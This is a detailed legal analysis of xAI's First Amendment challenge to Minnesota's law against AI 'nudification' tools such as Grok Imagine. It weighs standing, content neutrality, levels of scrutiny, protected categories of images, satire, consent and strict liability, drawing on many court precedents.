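Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports an exchange from January 2026, during the outcry over Grok's pictures. An account friendly to Musk wrote that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad," and Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The comparison was meant to defend Grok, but it fits Minnesota's theory of the case fairly well, because if Grok is like a pen, the speech belongs to the user and xAI has none to protect.

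First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News that companies clearly have First Amendment rights in "expressive technology", though he found the rights of users and recipients the more interesting question. In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) wrote that the case may soon clarify some limits on the government's power to regulate AI. Courts have so far said very little about whether a generative model's output is speech.

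The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech, much like the dialogue in a video game. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the words were speech, writing that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model would be. She let most of the suit proceed, including claims that treated the application as a defective product.

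The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites *Garcia* for that last point, as support for treating Grok as a product, but leaves out two things that make the decision less useful to the state. First, Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeals court could take up the question. Second, she held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, which gives a company that supplies an image generator a good claim to do the same for its users. *Garcia* therefore supports at most half of Minnesota's threshold argument, which is that xAI can assert neither its own speech rights nor those of its users.

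Scholars have gone further than the courts. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should generally cover what AI systems produce, although the systems themselves have no rights. They think some protection may come from the rights of a system's creators, but more comes from its users' rights to read or see what it produces and to use it in making their own speech. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a system such as GPT-4 produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating that sentence. The developers have built something that can produce almost any sentence, so he does not count any particular one as their message.

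Salib's argument is hard to answer on the narrow question of xAI's own speech. If the company's engineers had wanted to mock the vice president, they could have published a picture of him themselves. Instead, they offered Grok Imagine, which lets users mock him, flatter him or depict him neutrally. The company does make choices that affect every picture, such as which images to train the model on, how lifelike to make the results and which requests to refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, questioned whether that reasoning would hold if a platform let an AI tool make those decisions, because then perhaps no person would have made an expressive choice about a given post. Her doubt applies even more strongly to Grok's pictures.

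xAI also has practical reasons not to press the claim of authorship. Its best evidence might be Grok Imagine's "Spicy" mode, which gives pictures a sexual tone chosen by the company. The state's brief mentions that mode among the risks for which SpaceX has set money aside. The more of itself xAI puts into the pictures, the more the pictures look like its own work when someone sues over them, which is also a problem under Section 230.

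Users have a better claim to First Amendment protection than xAI does. Someone who asks for an image of two governors as sumo wrestlers has had an idea and chosen a way to express it, and the joke is that person's even if software made the image. Courts already treat the results as speech when a person publishes them. Christopher Kohls used an AI-generated voice in a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, then challenged California's restrictions on deceptive election material. In 2025 a federal court struck down the main restriction on First Amendment grounds. Kosseff told MPR News that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California had, since California was restricting political speech. Minnesota may well have a better reason for regulating, but the California case still shows that a video made with software is speech.

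Cases are harder when the user contributes almost nothing. A person who uploads a photograph and types three words has perhaps expressed a wish, but the machine produced the image. Here the right to receive information matters more than the right to speak. As Kosseff pointed out, the Supreme Court has recognised for decades that the First Amendment protects people who want to read, hear or see something. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, though the ban applied only to pharmacists. Some pharmacists wished to advertise, however, so the precedent is limited. Scholars disagree about whether a right to receive speech can exist when no person is speaking.

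### Whether xAI can speak for its users

In its first brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote that the only First Amendment interests "arguably at stake" were those of users. The two sides therefore more or less agree that users have the most plausible speech claim, but disagree about whether xAI may bring it.

People may ordinarily assert only their own rights in court. Judges do not want to decide constitutional questions for someone with no stake in them, and the people who hold a right may have chosen not to use it. Under an exception set out in *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a litigant may raise someone else's rights if the litigant has suffered an injury, has a close relationship with that person, and can point to something that hinders that person from suing. Larry Powers, a white man on trial for murder, objected that the prosecutor had removed Black people from the jury. The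 Supreme Court let him assert the jurors' right to equal treatment, partly because a lawsuit would cost an excluded juror far more than it could win.

Minnesota argues that xAI can't assert its users' rights because it lacks a close enough relationship with them and nothing stops them from suing for themselves. Users can sue, but the law places no duty on them, so they will never have to defend an enforcement action, and each has lost only the ability to make certain pictures. A Minnesotan who can't get a picture of the vice president in swimming trunks has little incentive to sue, much like a juror who has been excluded from a trial.

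xAI says that it need not satisfy all of this, because it is bringing an overbreadth challenge. Since the overbreadth rule exists for people too wary of a penalty to reach a court, it would be self-defeating to insist that only they may invoke it. In *Gooding v. Wilson* (1972), a man had threatened to kill a police officer. The Supreme Court set aside his conviction without deciding whether the First Amendment protected his own words, because the Georgia statute under which the state had charged him also covered language that it plainly did protect. Wilson had nothing much in common with the people whose speech saved him.

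Wilson had been speaking, but Minnesota says xAI has not. *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984) is closer to xAI's position. Maryland barred charities from spending more than 25 percent of what they raised on fundraising. Munson, a business that raised money for charities and commonly charged a larger share than that, sued, arguing that the limit violated the charities' freedom of speech. The state objected that Munson was not a charity. The Court let the company sue and struck down the law by five votes to four. It found that Munson stood to lose business under the limit and would argue the charities' case properly, because their fundraising was central to its dealings with them and its interests in the lawsuit matched theirs.

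Minnesota accepts that *Munson* relaxes the rule but argues that xAI fails its last condition. The company in that case wanted charities to do more of what Maryland had restricted, while the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says xAI doesn't want its users to do anything Minnesota has restricted. The state cites xAI's rule against "nudifying real persons", its account bans and its suit against a user. It also quotes SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which warned investors that third parties might use the company's AI for improper purposes. The state concludes that xAI's interests are "actually opposed" to those of the users it proposes to represent.

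This is obviously right about users who want to undress their neighbours, but on Minnesota's own reading the law affects other users too. It also covers the man edited into a Speedo and, it seems, the politician as a shirtless strongman, though neither picture "nudifies" anyone in ordinary English. If xAI's terms allow such pictures, the company wants to offer the service and those users want to use it, so their interests align as those of Munson and the charities did. The state cannot easily defend a definition that extends to swimwear and, in the same brief, treat xAI's ban on nudification as covering the same ground. The warning to investors adds little, since it also lists phishing and copyright infringement and does not mention people who make pictures of politicians.

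The size of this group depends on what xAI permits in practice. In January the company promised to stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, which causes some difficulty for its argument. To the extent that the same block applies in Grok Imagine, the group excludes the man in the Speedo and includes only milder or more fanciful pictures that the filters let through. xAI could settle much of this by showing which requests it accepted before the law took effect and refused afterwards. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the company had altered the product in the state by the time the judge ruled in September, so a comparison should be possible.

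The consenting adult is a worse example for xAI. The company's terms, as the state quotes them, forbid a woman from using Grok to make a nude version of her own photograph, so xAI would be defending her right to do something it prohibits. That might not matter under *Gooding*, because a litigant entitled to argue overbreadth can point to all the protected speech that a law covers. But a judge who read the language of *Munson* strictly might let xAI argue only for the users it is willing to serve.

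Other decisions suggest that courts are seldom so strict with sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let an Oklahoma beer seller argue that the state discriminated against young men by making them wait until 21 to buy beer that young women could buy at 18. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), it let booksellers raise their customers' rights against a law on displaying sexual material where children might see it, before the state had enforced the law against anyone. Like the booksellers, xAI is suing before enforcement because a seller who fears a penalty will withdraw the product, and customers will go without it. A seller who bans some customers for misconduct still has an interest in the others being able to buy.

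Minnesota asked the court in August to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI lacks standing and has no speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). Judge Frank resolved neither point when he refused to block the law in September. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he called the constitutional issues "complex" and expected to consider them with the state's motion. If he or the Eighth Circuit accepts the standing objection, xAI could remedy the problem fairly simply by finding a Minnesota cartoonist who uses Grok within its rules and asking the court to add that person as a plaintiff.

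## Whether the law regulates content or conduct

If xAI may argue for Grok's users, or one of them joins the suit, the court still has to choose between strict scrutiny and intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to meet. The choice depends on whether the law is content-based, as xAI says, or merely regulates a tool, as Minnesota says. xAI has the stronger argument on this point.

### What an official has to look for

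If a user uploads a photograph of a man in a suit and asks Grok Imagine to put mountains behind him, the Minnesota law does not apply. If the same user asks the same software to edit that photograph so the man is wearing swimming trunks, xAI may owe up to $500,000. To determine whether xAI broke the law, an official has to check the finished picture for a thigh or a chest.

The main precedent on xAI's side is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). An Arizona town set different limits on the size of outdoor signs and how long they could stay up, depending on the kind of message. Signs giving directions to a small church's Sunday service were allowed less space and much less time than signs for political candidates. Nobody suggested that the town disliked churches, but the Supreme Court held that its motives made no difference, because a law that draws lines by subject matter is content-based on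 its face and must pass strict scrutiny.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office points out that the law treats fake nudes of politicians and pop stars the same way. That shows the legislature wasn't taking sides in a debate, but the Court also said in *Reed* that a law can be content-based even if it treats every opinion on a subject alike.

Both sides can use *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had kept most people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics, and the Court called the law content-neutral even though it applied only at those clinics. Minnesota cites the case for that result. The Court reasoned that the police only had to see where a person stood to know whether she had broken the law, and that the law would have been content-based if they had needed to examine what she was saying. Applying Minnesota's law requires an official to do something close to that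 with a picture from Grok.

The case most like this one is *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), because it concerned a technology. Congress had banned nearly all automated calls to mobile phones, but in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts to the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls sued. A ban on all such calls would have been content-neutral, but under the exemption callers could use them to ask for a student loan payment and not for a vote. Because the law depended on a call's content, the Court struck down the exemption.

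By the same reasoning, Minnesota could have avoided regulating content by restricting all automatic editing of pictures of real people. Oddly, the doctrine means that a legislature can sometimes get a more lenient test by banning more. But the broader law would suppress far more speech and might well fail even that test.

### A feature defined by the pictures it makes

The Attorney General's Office replies that the law regulates conduct, namely "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature". It notes that xAI's witness called the nudification technology an "image-editing feature" and said the company could switch it off selectively. This argument draws on court decisions that treat some computer code as functional.

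The nudification feature is difficult to regulate as conduct alone because it can't be defined without describing what images show. By contrast, a legislature could regulate infinite scrolling without mentioning the content of the posts, and a rule requiring image editors to record every edit would apply regardless of what the edits showed. The same product can add mountains or swimming trunks to a picture, and Minnesota's law distinguishes between those edits based on the resulting image.

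The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes Minnesota's answer harder to defend. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban as it applied to her. Colorado said it was regulating a treatment, and two lower courts agreed. Minnesota took Colorado's side in a brief that Ellison filed with other attorneys general. The Supreme Court ruled for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the First Amendment "is no word game", and that a law which mostly governs conduct gets no less demanding review when a state applies it to speech alone.

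Gorsuch allowed for laws that burden speech only incidentally. A state may restrict speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, that is part of a separate unlawful act. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires does not face strict scrutiny just because it stops a protester from burning a flag.

The fire ban example doesn't help Minnesota, because fires are dangerous whatever people burn, whereas Minnesota objects to an edited picture only if it shows certain body parts. The contraband example does help with some pictures. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague to post online is preparing to commit an offence that exists apart from the nudification law. But a woman who asks for a nude version of her own photograph isn't, and neither is someone who makes a fake nude to mock the governor. The legislature can't solve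 this problem by declaring the picture itself unlawful, because the same reasoning could justify any ban on speech.

In its brief, Minnesota relies on a related rule that states may regulate conduct even when people carry it out partly through language. It takes the rule from *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa*, which the Eighth Circuit decided on 12 August 2026, two days before the state filed the brief. The classic example is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars. The picketing was speech, but it pressed the company to join a boycott that violated Missouri's law on restraint of trade. Without a separate offence of that kind, the rule would cover very little of what Grok's ordinary users ask for.

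NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies that regularly sues over state internet laws, reads *Chiles* as the end of the "labeling game" in which states call speech conduct. That reading goes a little too far when applied to Grok, because Chiles was speaking her own words to clients, while xAI supplies software. Colorado's law also favored one viewpoint, since it let a counsellor help a client accept being gay but not help a client who wanted to change.

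Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, stressed the second difference. She wrote that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question, because the Court has often relaxed its review where it saw no realistic risk that the government was suppressing ideas. As an example, she cited a 2024 decision in which the Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a limit on trademarks.

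This argument is probably Minnesota's best route to a less demanding test. A ban on realistic fake nudes of real people does not clearly suppress any idea. Pictures of politicians complicate the argument, because a government might want to suppress ridicule of the powerful, but nothing suggests that Minnesota's legislators had that in mind. Still, Kagan was writing for two justices, and she accepted that content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny, so a district judge would take a risk by treating her exception as the law.

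### Whether the harm is a "secondary effect"

The state next argues that a court should look at the law's purpose. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required bands at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician because neighbours had complained about the noise. The Court upheld the rule and called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration". But the harm from the noise didn't depend on what the songs were about. The Court later explained in *Reed* that a good purpose helps a law only if the law is neutral on its face, and Minnesota's law is hard to call neutral because it incorporates a list of body parts.

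Rules on strip clubs and adult cinemas are an exception, so Minnesota relies on them. In *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a city keep adult cinemas at least 1,000 feet from homes, churches, parks and schools. The ordinance singled out cinemas by the films they showed, but the Court treated it as content-neutral because the city was concerned with "secondary effects" such as crime and falling property values. The Court applied similar reasoning to nude dancing in *Pap's A.M.*, as did the Eighth Circuit in *SOB, Inc. v. County of Benton* (2003), which the Attorney General's Office also cites. The office adds a 2025 decision about sex trafficking around clubs in Jacksonville. It argues that Minnesota's law likewise targets "harmful weaponizations of nudity", not ideas.

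Those effects were secondary because they did not come from the audience's response to the show. A strip club may bring drunks and prostitution to a street, and a council can measure both without referring to the content of the dancing. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about signs that criticised foreign governments outside their embassies, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that listeners' reactions to speech are not secondary effects. A majority of the Court has since adopted that view, and in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) the Court refused to extend the doctrine to the primary effects of sexual programmes on children who might see them.

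Minnesota replies in its brief that the injury occurs "at the moment of nudification", before anyone except the user has seen the picture. On that view, the harm resembles a trespass more than an insult, because it does not depend on how the woman reacts to the picture, which she may never learn exists.

The trespass consists of showing a woman undressed. If Grok put her in a raincoat instead, the injury would disappear, whereas the noise from a bandshell remains whatever song is played. However serious the harm is, it comes directly from what the picture shows, so the cases on adult venues do not fit. The state itself warns that people will use the images "to demean, objectify, and harass women and children", which they can do only because of what the images convey.

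A privacy argument might have succeeded with a different statute. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing private sexual images. It called the law content-neutral because guilt depended on how the sharer had obtained the image and whether the person in it had consented to its release, so the same photograph could be lawful or unlawful to share. Other courts have doubted that reasoning, since the law still singled out sexual images. Minnesota cannot use it to argue for intermediate scrutiny because its legislature left consent out of the statute, which also made the law broader.

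### When inspecting speech is not enough

Under the third answer, officials do have to look at the picture, but that alone does not make the law content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court wrote that a restriction "may require some evaluation of the speech and nonetheless remain content neutral." Austin let businesses put digital displays on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitise signs that advertised something elsewhere, so an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied. The Court held that this was not enough to make the rule content-based, because the inspector read the sign only to find out where the business was, and the rule treated a church and a casino the same way.

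Under *City of Austin*, a law is not content-based merely because an official must look at the speech to apply it. The case helps Minnesota little beyond that. The Austin inspector read a sign to check whether it advertised something located elsewhere, whereas an official who examines a picture from Grok is checking whether it shows what the law forbids.

The state could make better use of the case by starting with the word "original" in the law's definition of nudifying. A photograph of a swimmer in a Speedo is lawful, but an identical picture that Grok makes from a photograph of him in a suit is not. Whether a picture breaks the law depends partly on its relation to another picture, much as Austin's rule depended on a sign's relation to a place. The state could add that the law restricts only one way of making pictures, since it doesn't cover cameras or skilled editing.

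A law can restrict a method and a subject at once. The law in *Barr* restricted a method, automated calling, and the political consultants could have dialled by hand. Among pictures made with easy tools, Minnesota forbids only those that reveal an intimate part. The Attorney General's Office argues that xAI's comparisons with edits that add a dramatic landscape or soften the light operate at "too high a level of generality", and that such edits are no more expressive than nudity. That may be true, but a law against adding landscapes would also be content-based.

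### TikTok and the Texas age checks

In 2025 the Supreme Court twice applied intermediate scrutiny to internet laws whose challengers had asked for strict scrutiny. The first was a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's justification, preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users, did not refer to the content of anything on TikTok.

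Minnesota cites TikTok v. Garland in setting out the intermediate scrutiny test, but it has no comparable justification for its own law. The TikTok law was justified by the need to protect data on 170 million people, which would be just as sensitive whatever the videos were about. Minnesota's reason for passing its law depends on what the images produced by tools like Grok show.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* is more useful to Minnesota. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that their visitors were adults. That law plainly depended on content, but the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) still applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The Court reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for children, and that this power includes the ordinary means of exercising it, such as asking for proof of age. It therefore considered any burden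 on adults "incidental", even though the First Amendment protects their right to see the same material. In her dissent, which SCOTUSblog quotes, Kagan thought it obvious that a law that burdens adults because of a website's content calls for strict scrutiny.

Minnesota could adapt the *Paxton* majority's reasoning and argue that because it may ban CSAM and obscenity, it may also regulate the tools that produce them, and that the loss of a few lawful images is incidental. The last step is the weak one. A Texan adult who shows proof of age can see everything on the website, while a Minnesotan who wants a lawful picture of a politician in a Speedo cannot get one from Grok at all. The Court in *Paxton* described age checks as a condition on access. *Reno v. ACLU* is the more natural precedent for a ban. In that case, the Court struck down a federal indecency law partly because many websites had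 no workable way to screen out children without also shutting out adults.

Commentators disagree about *Paxton*'s likely influence. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that the decision could erode free speech unless lower courts confine it to its facts. An article of the same name from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the decision is unlikely to help courts uphold other content-based restrictions. A judge who wanted to apply the easier test in Minnesota could cite *Paxton*, but would have to read the decision broadly.

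### Which fake nudes the First Amendment protects

The choice of test matters only for speech that the First Amendment protects. If nearly all the pictures that Minnesota bans were CSAM or obscenity, xAI would gain little by proving that the law is content-based. The state sometimes suggests in its brief that they are, but its own evidence is less clear. It repeats an estimate that about 23,000 of the three million sexualised pictures from January 2026 showed children. That number is appalling, but it is less than one percent of the total, so it matters a good deal whether the First Amendment protects fake images of adults.

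The law is easier to defend when it applies to images of children, though not as easy as the state suggests. *New York v. Ferber* concerned a bookseller who sold sexual films of boys. The Supreme Court let New York punish him whether or not the films were obscene, largely because making such films requires abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court therefore refused to extend *Ferber* to wholly virtual images, which record no abuse. Obscenity law can still cover those images, but the Minnesota law does not, because it protects only identifiable individuals and a child invented by software is not one.

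The pictures Minnesota is most worried about, which put a real girl's face on a body that isn't hers, fall between the film and the wholly virtual image. The Court remarked in 2002 that such altered images affect real children and are closer to the films in *Ferber*, but it did not rule on them because nobody had challenged the part of the federal law that covered them.

The Eighth Circuit considered the question in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), which binds Judge Frank and any three-judge panel that hears xAI's appeal. Jeffrey Anderson had put a girl's face onto a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her. Prosecutors argued that the First Amendment did not protect the image. The court declined to hold this because no child had taken part in the sex depicted, and the Supreme Court had recently tied *Ferber* more closely to the abuse behind an image. It applied strict scrutiny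 instead. Anderson still lost because the court found no less restrictive way to protect the girl from the psychological harm of his sending the image.

In the Eighth Circuit, then, *Ferber* does not settle the status of every pornographic fake of a real child, although the state's brief implies that it does. Other appeals courts have been more willing to treat altered images as unprotected, and the Fifth Circuit openly disagreed with *Anderson* in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). The Eighth Circuit had earlier held an image unprotected in *United States v. Bach* (2005), where the picture combined one boy's head with another boy's body. Grok's invented bodies match neither *Anderson* nor *Bach* exactly, though a body that looks like a child's is presumably closer to *Bach*. Both decisions upheld the law being challenged, so they give xAI little help.

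The ban is harder for the state to defend when the fakes depict adults. Some of these images are obscene under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), but nudity alone does not make an image obscene. For the rest, the state cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), the basis for its claim that "revenge porn" is unprotected.

*Casillas* does not support that claim. Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a video of her having sex with another man, then sent it to others. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the state's law against sharing such images restricted some protected speech, but upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny. The court would have had no reason to apply that test if the images were unprotected. The case does help the state in another way, because the court found a compelling interest in protecting people's sexual privacy. However, a state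 court's reading of the First Amendment does not bind a federal judge.

Minnesota might ask the federal courts to recognise a new unprotected category. In its brief, the state already groups CSAM, obscenity and other fake nudes as "digital sexual victimization". In *Chiles*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that governments cannot combine separate traditions of regulation into a new, broader category with less protection. Colorado had tried to do so with laws on medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice. A state would need historical evidence for its particular category, and automatic nudification has almost no history.

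The First Amendment limits the distinctions a state may draw even within unprotected speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), a teenager was charged under a city ordinance for burning a cross in a Black family's yard. The Minnesota courts had read the ordinance to cover only fighting words, which are unprotected. The Supreme Court still struck it down because it singled out fighting words about race, religion or gender. But the Court allowed distinctions that rest on the very reason a category is unprotected, such as a law that specially punishes threats against the president, and distinctions that carry no real risk of suppressing ideas.

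Minnesota relies on those exceptions, and they probably suffice for part of its law. A legislature that banned only obscene pictures of identifiable people would be singling out some obscene pictures to protect privacy, with no apparent interest in anyone's opinions. But the law also covers the picture of the man in the Speedo, which belongs to no unprotected category, so *R.A.V.* gives no reason to apply a less demanding test to a ban on it.

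Strict scrutiny is the more likely test for pictures like that one under current precedent, unless a court adopts Kagan's view or extends *Paxton*. *Anderson* and *Casillas* show that a law on sexual images can survive strict scrutiny. But both defendants had deliberately sent an image to someone, and the *Casillas* statute applied only if the sender knew or should have known that the person depicted did not consent. Minnesota wants the same result for a law that requires neither sharing nor knowledge and applies even when the subject consented.

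## How much lawful speech the law reaches

When xAI asked for an injunction, it told the court that the law "punishes a large amount of innocuous and protected speech", according to MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026). A law can cover some lawful pictures and still survive, so much depends on whether that amount is large. xAI has five complaints about the law's breadth. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers four in the body of its main brief and the fifth in a footnote, because it thinks the fifth concerns the state's interest and has little to do with breadth.

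### Swimwear and bare chests

xAI complains that the law covers pictures with no nudity in them, such as the man in the Speedo. The state replies that avoiding nudity was never the purpose, and that the law protects each person's choice of what to show.

A woman whose colleague turns her staff photograph into a picture of her in a bikini has a real grievance, even if she wears one at the beach. But the state cites no case that treats this grievance as a compelling reason to restrict speech. The compelling interest in *Casillas* was sexual privacy, and the video in that case showed a woman having sex. The Supreme Court has also been wary of appeals to dignity. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), it refused to let the preacher Jerry Falwell collect damages for his distress over a magazine's mock interview about sex with his mother. Falwell was a public figure, though, and nobody believed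 the interview, so the case supports people who mock public officials more than it supports the colleague.

xAI's best precedent here is *Erznoznik*, the case about drive-in cinemas. The Court objected that Jacksonville's ordinance would keep a cinema from showing a baby's buttocks or the naked body of a war victim. Minnesota's list is longer than Jacksonville's, which had no thighs on it and no men's chests. But the city was trying to protect passers-by, and the Court's answer was that they could look away. The woman in the bikini picture can't protect herself by looking away, and unlike the actors in a film, she never agreed to appear. *Erznoznik* shows that a legislature may not treat bare skin as harmful in itself. Minnesota can fairly say that it has a different harm in mind.

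The law's list of body parts does not match the harm. The list in the bill as introduced in the Minnesota Legislature (2025) covered only the genitals, the pubic area, the anus and women's nipples. The list that replaced it also covers images in which software changes someone's trousers into running shorts. An online shop that lets customers upload a photograph and see themselves in a swimsuit would have to worry about the law too, and such pictures may well be the most common lawful ones it covers. The US Justice Department argued more generally, in a statement of interest on 18 August, that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law, but it took no position on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

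### Satire and other pictures of value

xAI also objects that the law makes no exception for pictures with political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value. That omission is less damaging than it sounds. The New York statute in *Ferber* had no such exception either. The Supreme Court accepted that it might reach medical textbooks or photographs in *National Geographic*, but doubted that these made up more than "a tiny fraction" of what the statute covered, and left them for later cases. Nor would an exception guarantee that the law survived. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty even though it exempted works of serious value, using almost the same list as xAI's. Most of what people say to one another has no serious value of any kind, the Court pointed out, and the First Amendment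 protects it anyway.

The ban may also reach fewer of xAI's examples than it first appears. An anatomical drawing shows no identifiable person. When a surgeon edits a photograph of a patient's bare chest to show the likely result of an operation, the original already shows her breasts, so the edit arguably reveals nothing new. Political pictures are harder to exclude on these grounds.

The state gives two answers about satire, both of which came up in connection with the shirtless strongman. It says a satirist can use a different tool, such as Photoshop, and the brief adds that a picture made that way "could more easily be identified as fake". It also says the realism test fully exempts satire.

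The state takes its definition of parody from *Hustler* and a later libel case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Those cases protect statements that nobody could take as factual. They don't hold that all satire is like that, and some satire depends on the audience briefly believing it. The satirical newspaper *The Onion* argued in a 2022 Supreme Court brief that parody works by fooling people first and that a label would ruin the joke. The brief supported an Ohio man whom police had arrested for parodying their Facebook page. A photorealistic picture of the vice president in swimming trunks may work the same way.

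The Eighth Circuit has already considered a realism test much like this one. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) examined Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes, which covers material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something the person depicted really said or did. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, had labelled his video "PARODY" and noted that parts of it were edited or generated. The court held that he had no standing to challenge the law because a video with that label did not meet the test. This appears to support the state's claim about satire.

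But when Musk shared the video on X, he didn't mention that it was a parody or that software had generated any of it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog recounting the case. Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, then shared Musk's post without a label either. The joke was the same in all three posts. If the label is what takes a video outside the law, *Kohls* doesn't help a satirist who wants the audience to work out the joke for themselves. Labels may also be less useful under the nudification law, whose test is about the body and not the scene.

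The state's two answers conflict, as the strongman example showed, unless the state means that the law exempts only satire that looks fake. The remark about Photoshop suggests that the attorney general's office means roughly this. But xAI is asking about photorealistic satire, which such an exemption would not cover. The state's only answer for those pictures is that people can make them by hand.

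The Supreme Court considered a similar argument about other ways to speak in *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994). Ladue, a suburb of St Louis, banned most signs at people's homes, and Margaret Gilleo put one in her window protesting against the Gulf War. The city said she could hand out leaflets, write letters or telephone people instead. The justices unanimously ruled for her, partly because a sign at home is unusually cheap and convenient and some people have no practical substitute for it. They assumed for the sake of argument that the ordinance was content-neutral, so the case helps xAI even under intermediate scrutiny. Someone who has a good idea for a picture but no skill with an image editor is rather like Gilleo. The comparison is imperfect because Ladue had closed off a whole medium, while Grok can still draw a governor as a nude cartoon or in any outfit that covers his chest and thighs.

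Ellison could reduce the problem by formally adopting a reading of the law that exempts realistic satire. A federal court has to consider such a reading, but it doesn't have to accept one that the law's text doesn't support. In *Stevens*, the government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, and the Court replied that it would not uphold an unconstitutional law merely because officials promised to use it responsibly. Ellison's reading also wouldn't bind a politician who sued xAI over a picture of himself.

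### Pictures of people who agreed

Fortune (2026) reported that Ellison first responded to the lawsuit by calling it appalling to use AI to make nude images of people "against their will." xAI's objection here is that the law treats willing people the same way. The state again answers that they can use a camera, arguing in its brief that "the end result is the same."

A real photograph is often a poor substitute for a generated one. It shows what the woman's body looks like, whereas a generated picture shows an invented body. Someone who cares about her privacy might prefer the generated picture, but the state is telling her to take the photograph, which reveals more. Sometimes the picture also has to be fake to serve its purpose. In 2025 Laura McClure, a member of New Zealand's Parliament, held up in the chamber an AI-generated nude of herself that she had made at home within minutes, to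 argue for a law against such images. A real photograph would not have made her point. If a Minnesota senator did the same using an ordinary nudification site, the site would be breaking the law.

The state has a better reply, which its brief does not develop. Software can't tell who is in a photograph or whether that person consented, and if the law excused every company whose users ticked a box claiming consent, every abuser would tick it. This is a good reason to distrust a user's word but a weaker reason to ignore real consent, because the legislature could have excused the company only where the person depicted had in fact agreed, and left it liable if the user lied. The girl in the prom photograph would have had the same protection under that rule. Under strict scrutiny, the lack of any consent exception is probably the hardest part of the law's scope to defend.

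### Liability without knowledge

xAI's complaint about strict liability is of another kind, because it doesn't depend on the picture being lawful. The company says that even an AI provider that forbids nudification and enforces its rules faces penalties for whatever gets through, and that the threat will make such providers block lawful pictures too.

The Supreme Court accepted an argument like this from the bookseller in *Smith v. California*. The Eighth Circuit went further in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992). Missouri had required video shops to keep certain violent films in a separate area and not rent them to anyone under 17. The court held that the law was invalid because it was too broad, it was too vague, and a shop could break it without knowing what was on the tape. It wrote that any statute that chills speech must require knowledge.

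In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The First Amendment doesn't protect threats, but the Court held that the state also had to prove recklessness, meaning that Counterman consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his messages as threats of violence. Without such a requirement, people who are unsure what the law prohibits will also avoid some speech that it allows.

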